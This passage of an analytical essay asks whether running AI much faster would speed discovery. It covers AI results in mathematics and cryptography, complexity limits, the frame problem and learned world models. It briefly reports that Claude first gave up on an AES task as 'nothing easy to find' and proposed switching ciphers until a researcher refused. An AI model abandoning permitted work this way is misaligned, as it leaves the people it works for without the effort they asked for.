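In chess, searching and simulating are the same thing. In the cryptography projects, simulation was one tool among several. For HAWK, Claude read widely in the published research, reasoned about the mathematics and ran computational experiments. For AES, it proposed a series of ways to transform the problem, rejected several before finding the one that worked, and then tested that one both mathematically and by computer. There was plenty of trial and error, mostly with ideas, and simulation helped Claude decide which ideas to keep.

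Calling this "search" is informative only if it helps predict what more speed would do. The first AES runs are a useful test of that. Claude produced nothing and concluded that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher. The researcher told it that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and so don't try. Claude then reorganised how it worked to look for new ideas. When it later proposed switching ciphers, the researcher refused. The crucial idea came three days after the researcher's last message of encouragement.

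Running the first version of the project a million times faster would only have made Claude give up sooner. The same system, running at the same speed, succeeded after a few sentences of prompting. The researcher contributed no cryptography but judged that the problem was worth more effort, and Claude would not have made the extra attempts without that judgement.

Some problems seem to have gone unsolved mostly for lack of persistence. The cycle double cover conjecture says that if no single broken link would split a network in two, one can choose loops in it that together use every link exactly twice. Spencer reports in *AI solves 50 year old maths problem in one hour* that OpenAI's system proved it with 64 agents, using an approach from the 1970s that people had never managed to make work in the hardest cases. Even if each agent worked 30 times as fast as a person, the hour would amount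 to about a year of full-time work by one mathematician. Mathematicians had surely spent far more than that on the problem over half a century, so speed alone does not explain the result.

Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that OpenAI's system disproved a conjecture with familiar tools. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the system had invented nothing fundamentally new and "just executed like an amazing mathematician".

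So premise 3 is true of these problems only if "possibilities" includes ideas as well as the steps of a simulation. In that case, a faster machine can make more attempts, but how useful each attempt is depends on judgement, which is part of what premise 1 assumes.

### The attempts nobody reports

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems where mathematicians had made no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and said each cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

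The published figures don't include the number of problems OpenAI tried, which makes a large difference. If it tried only these ten, it spent at most $20,000. If it tried 500 at the same price, it spent about $1 million, or $100,000 per solution, and solved 2% of the problems it tried.

The problems that AI systems solve may also be easier than they look. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. An easy solution can then go unnoticed for decades. An AI company that searches the literature for problems its systems can solve will tend to find the ones with easy solutions first.

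Not every success fits this description. The Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes equations one of its seven prize problems in 2000, so nobody chose that target because a machine was good at it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it started work on September 1, 2026, a week before it announced a proof that solutions of the equations can break down in finite time. The announcement raised questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. If the proof drew on that research, OpenAI's week of work was the last stage of a longer human effort.

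Some failures become public. Anthropic reports that it has so far improved three other widely studied algorithms by less than a factor of ten. OpenAI had to withdraw three manuscripts in algebraic geometry in October after someone found a sign error. Formalising the manuscripts in Lean would have caught the mistake, but OpenAI had not done this for any of the three.

Machines can now solve some very hard problems in days, but these successes are much weaker evidence of how long a machine would take to solve a problem that somebody else picked.

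### Why hard problems stay hard

Computer scientists study how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. A standard example has a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The task is to find a setting of all the switches that satisfies every rule. Checking one setting is easy, but each extra switch doubles the number of settings. Ten switches have about a thousand settings, and a few hundred switches have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe.

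A million-fold speed-up lets a machine that tries every setting handle only about 20 more switches, because each added switch doubles the number of settings and 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. The same speed-up lets a machine multiply matrices with about 460 times as many rows, because the work grows as *n*<sup>2.25</sup>, where *n* is the number of rows.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method for the switch problem can avoid exponential growth. Many other results about what computers cannot do quickly came to rely on this proposal, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. On October 26, 2026 OpenAI announced that its system had refuted the hypothesis with a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential.

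This result doesn't remove the obstacle in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of the new method's two versions only tries every setting unless a problem has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> switches or rules. The observable universe contains roughly 2<sup>266</sup> atoms, so nobody will ever write down a problem large enough for the method to help. A better method may follow, as often happens after a first breakthrough.

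*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that it is still unknown whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists think not. If they are right, the quick and exact checks that make mathematics so favourable to the speed claim do not guarantee that answers can be found quickly. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect that even a superintelligence would face limits of this kind.

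Such limits usually concern the worst case. A problem can be hard in general even if most of the examples people care about are easy, and a clever mind may be good at recognising the easy ones. Cipher designers try to prevent this by making nearly every key hard to find. A computer that tried 10<sup>18</sup> keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try every key of the full AES-128 cipher, and one a million times faster would need 11 million years. Claude's attack on seven rounds of AES-128 does not extend to the full ten. Its attack on HAWK still takes exponential time, so it is impractical against the larger keys.

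### A theorem in an afternoon

The speed claim is already true for theorems that have proofs of reasonable length within reach of known methods. Current systems may find such a proof within hours or days, even if mathematicians have failed for decades. Lean can then check the proof without waiting for anything to happen in the physical world.

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. So a fast machine won't necessarily prove a given theorem within a time set in advance. If it has searched for a week and found nothing, the proof may need only one more idea, it may be extremely long, or it may not exist. A faster machine would reach the same point sooner but would be no better able to tell which of these was true.

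What counts as solving the problem also matters. A proof that Lean accepts settles whether the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, but mathematicians usually want to know why. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reports that OpenAI asked the MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead the effort to understand the refutation, and that Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo called the first version they received completely unreadable. The group rewrote it before publication and planned a fully readable proof, an online review meeting before the end of 2026 and an in-person meeting in 2027.

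## Deciding what a model must contain

The rules of chess settle in advance which facts matter: where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and a few details such as whether a king has already moved. To plan how to make coffee in simulation, a robot first needs a model of the kitchen, but no rules settle whether that model should include the water level in the kettle, the baby asleep next door or the pattern on the tiles. Premise 4 of the speed claim, that the model matches the world closely enough for its answers to hold, depends on the model including the right facts. AI researchers ran into this difficulty more than fifty years ago, in a form that looked like a tedious point about logic.

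### What an action leaves alone

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. They wanted programs to reason about actions in formal logic, where a conclusion must follow from statements that somebody has written down. *Monotonic solution of the frame problem* describes one of their examples, in which a person starts a telephone conversation. To prove that the plan would work, they had to add a statement that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

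The same thing happens with coffee. Suppose a programmer writes two rules:

- After the robot fills the mug, the mug is full.
- After the robot carries the mug to the table, the mug is on the table.

The robot fills the mug and then carries it to the table. The rules imply that the mug is on the table, but not that it is still full, because there is no rule that carrying a mug doesn't empty it. The programmer has to add that, and also that filling a mug doesn't move it, that neither action switches off the lights, and so on. Logicians call these additions frame axioms.

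With 100 actions and 100 facts, there are 10,000 action-fact pairs. If each action changes five facts, 500 pairs need a statement describing the change, and the other 9,500 need a statement that the action leaves the fact unchanged. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, count about twice as many, because they use one statement for a fact that stays true and another for a fact that stays false.

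It would be much easier to state once that nothing changes unless a rule specifies a change. This is awkward in ordinary logic, because a rule of thumb with open-ended exceptions requires new statements to be able to cancel earlier conclusions, which ordinary logic never allows. Researchers worked for years on logics that allow it.

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, found a way to keep ordinary logic. Instead of taking each action and listing what it leaves alone, he took each fact and listed what can change it. For any fact *F*, a single "successor-state axiom" says:

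*F* is true after an action if and only if the action makes *F* true, or *F* was true before and the action does not make it false.

Brachman and Levesque give the example of a rule for when an object is broken. An object is broken after an action if it is fragile and the action was dropping it, if the action was a bomb exploding next to it, or if it was already broken and the action was not repairing it. Otherwise it is unbroken. The rule covers opening the fridge, answering the phone and electing a new prime minister without listing them.

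The 100 facts now need 100 statements, each about as long as the list of actions that can change that fact. Another 100 specify when each action is possible, and a few more specify that actions with different names are distinct. The total is a little over 200 statements instead of 10,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the technical problem is now more or less solved.

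Reiter called his method "a simple solution (sometimes)" in his paper's subtitle. It works if every action has a definite result and somebody has already listed everything that can change each fact. A programmer can write that list in a few hours for a toy world of blocks on a table, but for a real kitchen the list makes up most of what the robot needs to know.

### Three robots and a bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Dennett argued that a much larger problem lay behind the technical one and illustrated it with a story about three robots.

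The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has that fact in its memory but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

Its designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before carrying it out. R1D1 proves that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes while R1D1 is starting to prove that the wheels will make more turns than the wagon has wheels.

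The designers decide that a robot must distinguish relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. Their third robot, R2D1, sits outside the room doing nothing. When they shout at it, it says it is busy ignoring thousands of consequences it has found irrelevant and listing each one. The bomb goes off again while R2D1 is still making the list.

R1's mistake shows the problem with assuming that nothing changes unless a rule specifies the change. Dennett points out that a robot that reasoned this way about a late-night sandwich would carry the plate to the table and expect the turkey to still be in the kitchen. A programmer can add a rule that things on plates move with plates, but then has to deal with trays, lids, and spoons left in mugs.

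Making a sandwich, like making coffee, takes a great deal of knowledge that people don't notice they have. Dennett's examples include the fact that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives. He proposed that a robot has this kind of knowledge if unusual things surprise it, such as a beer glass glued to the shelf. To be surprised, the robot must have expected the glass to lift, without first considering the thousands of things that glasses do not do.

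One popular approach in the 1970s was to store stereotypes of familiar situations. The restaurant program that prompted Searle's Chinese room argument was one example. A robot with a stored routine for making coffee would look for a kettle, a tap and a mug, and ignore everything else. Dennett thought such systems did well while the world matched their stereotypes but could not recover when it didn't. In a house where the owner boils water in a saucepan, the robot might search the cupboards for a kettle indefinitely.

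### Could a fast robot check everything?

All three robots fail at a task with a time limit, and a faster robot would succeed if its list of consequences were short enough. If R2D1 has ten thousand consequences to list, a machine that handles a billion a second will finish in ten microseconds and have plenty of time to fetch the battery.

R1D1's problem is harder to solve, because there are infinitely many conclusions it could draw. It could deduce that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels, more times than there are wheels minus one, and so on. A robot that must draw all these conclusions before acting will never act, however fast it computes.

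A more sensible designer would have the robot check only the facts in its memory. If it has a million facts and makes a billion checks a second, it can check them all in a thousandth of a second. But facts often matter only in combination. The diver who sank in the harbour, for example, had never put together two things she knew about weight belts. Checking every pair of facts would take the robot a little over eight minutes, and checking every set of three would take more than five years.

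Running a million times faster cuts the time needed to check every set of three facts to under three minutes, but checking every set of four still takes well over a year. As with looking ahead in chess, a million-fold increase in speed helps surprisingly little, here adding only about one fact to each combination. A robot that could tell which hundred facts mattered would have fewer than four million sets of four to check, which would take four milliseconds even without the speedup.

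Perfect knowledge would not remove the difficulty either. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its action, including a 99.7% chance that the bomb will stay on the wagon. R1D1 still has to find that number among all the others and connect it with what will happen to the battery.

A defender of the speed claim has a better answer if the machine simulates the room instead of reasoning about it in sentences. In a physics engine, a bomb resting on a wagon moves when the wagon does, because the program calculates the forces between them. Objects that nothing pushes stay where they are, so frame axioms are unnecessary. R1 could have simulated its plan and found that the bomb would end up outside the door with the battery.

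This deals with R1's particular mistake, which is a real advantage of simulation over logic. But an ordinary physics engine treats a bomb as a box. It would predict an explosion only if its programmers had expected fuses and explosives to matter and had included them. In the kitchen, the same engine could show a mug sliding off a tilted tray, but it would not predict that the milk was sour or that the coffee grinder would wake the baby. Running the simulation faster would not help, because every run would leave out the same things.

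### Anything might matter

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the problem was deeper than any particular omission. He argued that in science nobody can say in advance which observations might bear on a theory, and that in everyday life, too, any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other. The baby, for example, becomes relevant to making coffee if the noise of the grinder could wake it. A robot therefore cannot safely consider only its beliefs about coffee, but if it considers everything it will never finish. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

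Fodor also doubted that "everything" was a definite collection. If every particle in the universe counts as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, then switching the fridge off changes a fact about every particle. A sensible robot would not keep track of fridgeons, but logic alone doesn't require it to track temperatures instead. Somebody has to choose which properties go into the model before the robot can check them all, and that choice determines much of what the robot can discover.

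The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the speed of search engines does not refute Fodor. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, out of billions, in a fraction of a second, but only once it has the right words to search for. The puzzle is how a machine could work out that it should look up bananas and mandolins.

The psychologist Steven Pinker replied in *So how does the mind work* that Fodor had credited ordinary common sense with what scientists had achieved together over thousands of years. A scientific community may eventually notice that some remote fact bears on a theory, but one person making coffee often fails to consider the noise of the grinder. If people don't consider everything, a machine doesn't have to either in order to match them. Fodor accepted that people take shortcuts but thought this left the question unanswered, because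 a shortcut that usually works must already reflect what usually matters.

Fodor seems right that the shortcuts need explaining, but Pinker's point makes them much easier to explain. The speed claim only requires a robot to be about as good as a person at deciding what to leave out. Drug research sets a higher standard, because whether a compound is safe may depend on an obscure enzyme that nobody has connected with the disease. Deciding what that model must contain would mean matching what a scientific community can find out over decades.

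### Knowing one's way around a kitchen

Hubert Dreyfus thought that rules for relevance could never work, because relevance depends on the situation. If a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, the relevant result is that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the relevant result is that the shelf is bare. A programmer could write separate rules for tea-making and cleaning, but the robot would then need further rules to recognise which situation it was in, and those would depend on a wider situation still, which Dreyfus called "a regress of contexts".

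He concluded that people do not use such rules. Drawing on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, he held that someone with long practice in kitchens does not start with a list of neutral facts and pick out the important ones. A person who wants coffee sees the kettle as something to fill and hardly notices the tiles. Things become relevant through skilful involvement in the task, and past experience has shaped what each situation calls for. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, similarly describes the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" respond to what matters in context.

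Dreyfus's account describes making coffee at home convincingly, but it is less clear what it explains. He held that when people meet something unfamiliar, their background familiarity with the world lets them step back and work out what is relevant, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he did not say how. The unfamiliar kitchen is the case that matters for the speed claim, because old habits are no help there with an odd-looking tap.

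Fodor and Dreyfus were mainly attacking programs that store knowledge as sentences and apply rules to them, not systems like today's. A language model has no such list of sentences. Training has adjusted billions of numbers so that the words of a question make some continuations more likely than others. People who write about making coffee often mention water and rarely mention tiles, and the model learns that pattern without anyone stating it as a rule. Learning many irrelevant facts also doesn't make a network of a given size slower to produce a word, so it avoids the delay that defeated R2D1.

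This looks like Dreyfus's account, in which past experience shapes the response directly, though he would have doubted that reading about kitchens could replace working in one. Training robots on recorded physical tasks answers part of that objection. Physical Intelligence's robot followed instructions in four kitchens it had never seen, so it must have picked out the objects that mattered from a lot of clutter. Researchers who wrote rules by hand never managed this outside toy worlds, but the result doesn't show what the robot would do if a mug were glued to the shelf.

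### Fifty metres to the car wash

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes a question that a Mastodon user put to four AI assistants in February 2026. The user wanted to get their car cleaned at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. All four assistants advised walking, and people discussing the post online soon connected it with the frame problem. The question mentioned the distance but not the need to bring the car, though any of the assistants could presumably have said that a car must be at the car wash to be washed.

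The company Opper AI put the question to 53 models, and only five answered correctly every time. Its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 71.5% of the 10,000 people who were also asked chose driving, the correct answer. That was a better result than 48 of the models achieved, but 2,850 people still chose walking. The experiment does little to weaken Pinker's point about common sense.

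A correct answer is not conclusive either, since a model may say "drive" out of caution without having considered the car. To find out, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a tiny change reverses the sensible choice. In one pair, the change is from a couch to a lamp. They scored each model by

*S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>,

where *p*<sub>A</sub> is how often it took the hidden requirement into account when the requirement applied, and *p*<sub>R</sub> is how often it behaved as if the requirement applied when it did not. A model that always chose the cautious option would look perfect on the usual kind of test and score zero on this one.

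| | Requirement applies (*p*<sub>A</sub>) | Requirement removed (*p*<sub>R</sub>) | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The best model slightly outscored the people, even though Li and colleagues had used those people's judgements to select the questions, which gave the people an advantage. This is strong evidence that trained systems can often judge what is relevant in everyday situations. The other nine models did worse than the people, mostly because they applied requirements that didn't apply. They also did especially badly on questions like the original one, where something has to be at the destination. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models chose driving only 46%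 of the time on average.

Experiments with seven models whose internal probabilities can be inspected suggest why. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Six of the models favoured walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and three kilometres, although the car has to be at the car wash whatever the distance. This requirement made driving more likely, but it did not determine the answer, as it should have. The seventh model answered correctly at every distance, apparently because it favoured walking only weakly in general, even for a trip to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

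Another test separates missing knowledge from unused knowledge. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests that invite calculation but contain something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. They kept the questions that models tended to get wrong, so this figure is a poor guide to everyday use. When they asked about the impossible part separately, models that had gone along with the request usually answered correctly. Dennett had written that a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff, for all its knowledge of cliffs, unless it can find the right facts at the right time.

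### Whether more thinking helps

A faster machine could think for longer before answering, which might fix these failures if they came from too little thinking. Li and colleagues tried several instructions that encourage more thought. Telling four models to think step by step changed their *S* by at most 0.013 in either direction. Asking for a list of everything that had to be true for the plan to work made GPT-5.4 slightly worse, because it listed requirements that did not exist.

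The most striking failure came from an instruction to imagine that the most obvious object or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's score fell from 0.84 to about 0.53 as it began to apply requirements almost indiscriminately. Its mistakes shifted from the kind the robot R1 made towards the kind R1D1 made, because it considered more consequences and more of the irrelevant ones affected its answer.

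Wu and colleagues report more encouraging results: short instructions closed much of the gap on their test. But every question in the test contains a trap, so an instruction that made a model suspicious of everything would also have raised its score. Instructions that work on their own can also fail within a longer prompt. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* and a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), both looked for instructions that fix the car-wash answer. In the follow-up, ten lines of instructions that had produced the right answer every time succeeded in at most 30% of trials when they were part of a 60-line prompt.

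Much longer reasoning could still help. Some of the models already reasoned before answering, and one added sentence is a weak substitute for a thousand times as much reasoning. Newer versions have also done better. On the test by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 scored ten percentage points higher than its predecessor, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. But that improvement came from changing the model, and running the older one faster would not have changed its tendencies.

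People also cope by looking. Dennett suspected that they stay out of trouble less by planning well than by remembering other people's blunders and checking often as they go. A robot whose model omits the water level can lift the kettle, notice that it is lighter than expected and go back to the tap. Making coffee is a forgiving problem because the robot can find most of what its model left out by checking the kitchen, though it can check only as fast as its arm can move. When a model of the human body leaves out an enzyme, the comparable check is to give somebody the drug.

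## Models learned from data

A programmer who writes a robot's model of a kitchen has to think of everything that might matter there. A robot that learns its model from recordings relies less on the programmer for this, because anything that regularly affects what happens next, such as the weight of a full kettle, tends to end up in the model. But nobody can check a learned model by reading it, as they could a list of rules, and it is never exactly right. Premise 4 of the speed claim, that the model matches the world closely enough, therefore depends on how the model's errors affect plans based on it.

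### Practising in imagination

A system that practises in imagination works in a loop:

1. It acts in the world, or watches someone else act, and records each observation, the action that followed and the result.
2. It fits a world model to the recordings by adjusting a neural network until the network predicts the results well.
3. It starts the model from a recorded situation and runs it forward, choosing actions and predicting what each would lead to.
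4. It adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to favour actions that worked in the imagined runs.

It then returns to the first step with the better policy. Only the first step has to run in real time, so the method is fastest when a little real experience supports a lot of simulated practice.

In 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton described Dyna, an early program of this kind. Its model was a table of what each move had led to. After every real move, Dyna used the table to simulate further moves, and it learned from both. Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives results for a small maze. Without simulated moves, the program needed about 25 trips to learn a nearly shortest route. With five simulated moves for each real one it needed about five trips, and with 50 it needed about three. The first trip took about 1,700 moves in every case, because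 simulated moves could not help until the program had reached the goal once.

A table works only if the program can list every situation it might meet. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) used neural networks instead. It looked ahead much as AlphaZero did, but it had to learn from play what its moves would lead to. Its model predicted only what the search needed: the reward, the likely outcome and the promising moves. It did not predict the next screen. MuZero at least matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and it also learned 57 Atari video games. For each Atari game it used 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. A version designed to use less data needed 200 million frames, or 39 days.

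Danijar Hafner and colleagues began the Dreamer series in the same year. A Dreamer program practises in short simulated sequences, then acts on what it has learned without searching ahead. In 2022 researchers at Berkeley used the method on a four-legged robot, which learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour of real practice.

Later versions tried to find diamonds in Minecraft, a video game in which a player starts with nothing in a newly generated world and has to gather materials and make a series of tools. Experienced players find diamonds in about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third Dreamer was the first program to find diamonds from scratch, without human play to imitate or a specially arranged series of easier tasks. Every copy the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, which is 58 days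 of continuous play at the game's 20 steps a second.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 without any practice in the real game. It learned from 2,541 hours of play recorded by paid contractors and practised only inside its world model. The researchers then tested it in 1,000 real games of an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in seven (0.7%). A version with the same world model that only imitated the players succeeded less often and took longer. Practice in the world model therefore gave Dreamer 4 some ability that the recordings alone had not, although it is still far worse than an experienced player.

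Gathering real experience doesn't have to take long. A hundred people playing at once could record 2,541 hours in about 25 hours. Most of the recordings don't need to include the players' mouse and keyboard actions. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the actions for only 100 hours, the model's ability to predict the effects of actions reached 85% of the level it achieved with all the actions on one measure, and 100% on another. Ordinary video, which is already abundant, might therefore supply much of what a world model needs to learn.

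On one high-end chip, the model generates 21 frames a second, and the game runs at 20. An imagined minute therefore takes about as long as a real one, and the time saved comes from running many imagined games at once.

### Pictures of a kitchen

Researchers use the term "world model" for several things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and models that predict future observations and actions together, and adds that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world. In *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), World Labs, a company led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, sorts such systems by what they produce.

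A renderer produces images for people to look at. A simulator produces the state of the world, meaning a description of what is where, how it is moving and what properties it has. A planner produces actions. If a mug is behind a closed cupboard door, a renderer can show the door opening on a convincing mug. A simulator keeps a record of the mug's position, shape and weight while the door is shut, so the same mug is there when it opens. Given a view of the cupboard, a planner computes how a robot's arm should move.

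A realistic video can therefore be a poor simulation. A closed kettle looks the same whether it is full or empty, but a robot needs more force to lift a full one. If a renderer shows an arm lifting a full kettle as easily as an empty one, most viewers will not notice, but a robot trained on that video will learn the wrong movement. World Labs concludes that people cannot trust renderers when designing a building or training a robot.

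World Labs sells software for making simulated worlds, so it has an interest in calling simulation the most important of the three. Dreamer 4 also complicates the division, because its world model generates images and an agent still learned useful skills inside it. Hafner and colleagues had a person try 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's model and inside earlier models of Minecraft. The person completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4's model and five in the best of the others, a version of Oasis. Oasis's images looked like the game, but after the player placed a few blocks, it would add large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model was more useful because its images responded correctly to the player's actions.

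Simulators also have difficulties. According to World Labs, three-dimensional data with physical properties attached is orders of magnitude scarcer than internet video. AI-generated shapes can look correct but pass through themselves or have the wrong scale, which leads to nonsensical physics. Simulating solid objects, liquids and cloth together, as a kitchen requires, also takes far more computation than simulating one kind alone. World Labs' *Research & Insights* lists the company's later work, including a July 2026 post on copying real places into simulation to train robots for real-world use, and a world model called Atlas in September.

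Google released Genie 4, a new version of its world model, in October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes a system that turns text or an image into a scene with sound that a user can explore in real time. The user can also type changes, such as new weather or an extra character. Google suggests that agents could learn skills in these scenes, which it calls "an infinite playground for robotics simulations".

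The same page lists serious limits. Objects and visual details can change over time, especially in longer sessions, and the model cannot reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. It supports only about a minute of continuous interaction. A robot could not use it to practise making coffee from start to finish, because a kettle takes longer than that to boil.

In Google's robotics example, a language model writes a detailed plan, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. A video of the robot succeeding is weak evidence that the plan would work in a real kitchen, because Genie 4 may simply be illustrating the captions.

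*Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Google's launch examples include no repeatable test that compares the model's physics with measurements. It also lists mistakes that viewers noticed in Google's demonstrations. A castle tower changed from square to round, and a helmet appeared on a motorcyclist. These scattered observations come from selected clips, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

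### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a world model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99. If its errors are independent and one wrong step makes every later step wrong, the chance of predicting *n* steps correctly is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred. An experienced Minecraft player takes about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get a diamond. A model would need an error rate of about one step in 35,000 to have an even chance of predicting the whole sequence correctly.

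Running such a model a million times faster would produce the hundredth step sooner, but that step would be wrong just as often.

The calculation is too pessimistic about some errors and too optimistic about others. It does not matter if the model gets the colour of a mug slightly wrong. But if the model wrongly predicts that the mug has tipped over, the next thing it has to predict is a situation that may be unlike its training data, where it is more likely to be wrong again. Google DeepMind's *Genie 3*, a page about Genie 4's predecessor, notes that inaccuracies tend to increase the longer the model keeps generating a world. (In chaotic systems, even tiny errors in the starting measurements grow rapidly, however good the model is.)

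To guard against this, Hafner and colleagues designed Dreamer 4 to add a little noise to the frames it has already generated before using them to predict the next one. This makes it less sensitive to small flaws in its own output. The model still takes into account only the last 9.6 seconds. That is six times as long as the best earlier Minecraft model, but a player needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond.

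### The plan that looks best

Another problem is that a system choosing between plans tends to pick one that its model overrates. Suppose a chemist's model scores 100 equally good molecules, and its errors are independent and normally distributed. If the chemist picks the molecule with the highest score, that score will on average be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations of the model's error, even though the model does not overrate molecules in general. With 10,000 molecules the figure is about 3.9, and with a million it is about 4.9. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect "the optimizer's curse" in 2006.

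A faster machine can score more plans, but the top-scoring plan will then be overrated by more. Scoring more plans is still worthwhile because real alternatives are rarely equally good. Suppose the true quality of the molecules varies as much as the model's errors do. The chemist should then expect, on average, only half of the winner's apparent lead over a typical molecule to be real. Even so, the top scorer among 100 molecules is really about 1.8 standard deviations better than average, and the top scorer among 10,000 is about 2.7 better, so the chemist is right to examine more.

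Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 10,000 relies on a flaw in a robot's model, for example by moving a mug through a cupboard door. The plan gets a perfect score in the model but fails in the kitchen. A search of 100 plans has a 1% chance of including such a plan, and a search of 10,000 has a 63% chance. A search of a million plans will almost certainly find one and choose it. Extra speed makes the result worse here, because the machine searches enough plans to find the flaws in its model.

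Training data can also make a model's predictions too optimistic. In part of Dreamer 4's training, half of the recordings showed players completing one of the tasks. A model that learned the game from those recordings might predict success too often. Hafner and colleagues therefore used only the other half, an ordinary sample of play, to train Dreamer 4 to predict the game.

### Looking again

The simplest remedy for accumulating error is to keep simulations short. A hundred steps can become ten runs of ten steps, each starting from a new observation. With an accuracy of 0.99 per step, each run has about a 90% chance of being right. A short run ends before the task does, so the system also has to learn to estimate how well things will go from there. Dreamer 4 learns such estimates, and its simulated runs start from moments in the recorded games. The estimates may also be wrong, but their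 errors do not build up frame by frame.

Observation also helps while a robot is carrying out a plan. Suppose a task has a hundred steps and each succeeds 99% of the time. If the robot can notice a failed step and retry it once, its chance of finishing rises from 37% to 99%. This assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first. Retrying works if the robot's grip slipped, but not if the mug it is lifting is stuck to the shelf.

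Averaging the predictions of several models reduces how much the chosen plan is overrated. With four models whose errors are independent, averaging halves the typical error, so the best-scoring of 100 equally good plans is overrated by 1.25 standard deviations of a single model's error instead of 2.5. But models that learn from the same recordings tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the variance of their errors is common to all four, averaging reduces the overrating only to about 2.0 standard deviations, and even an unlimited number of such models would leave it at about 1.8. Looking at where the models disagree may be more useful, since it shows which plans to check before relying on them.

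A system can also avoid plans that are very different from anything in its data. Dreamer 4's training penalises it for acting too differently from how it acted after imitating the human players. This keeps it out of situations where its model is unreliable, but it also discourages original plans, which are much of what people hope for from a very fast machine.

The most reliable remedy is to try the chosen plan in the world, record what happens and refit the model. If the plan relies on a flaw in the model, trying it will expose that flaw. Unlike the other remedies, this one requires a real-world trial, which a faster computer cannot speed up.

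### Taxis in Manhattan

A model can predict its training data well without having learned how the world behind the data works. To test for this, researchers need a world they know completely. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the street map of Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They turned journeys between intersections into lists of directions, such as "north, north-east, east", and trained networks of the kind used in language models to predict the next direction, without giving them the map.

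One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes. It found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time, and the next turn it predicted was legal almost every time.

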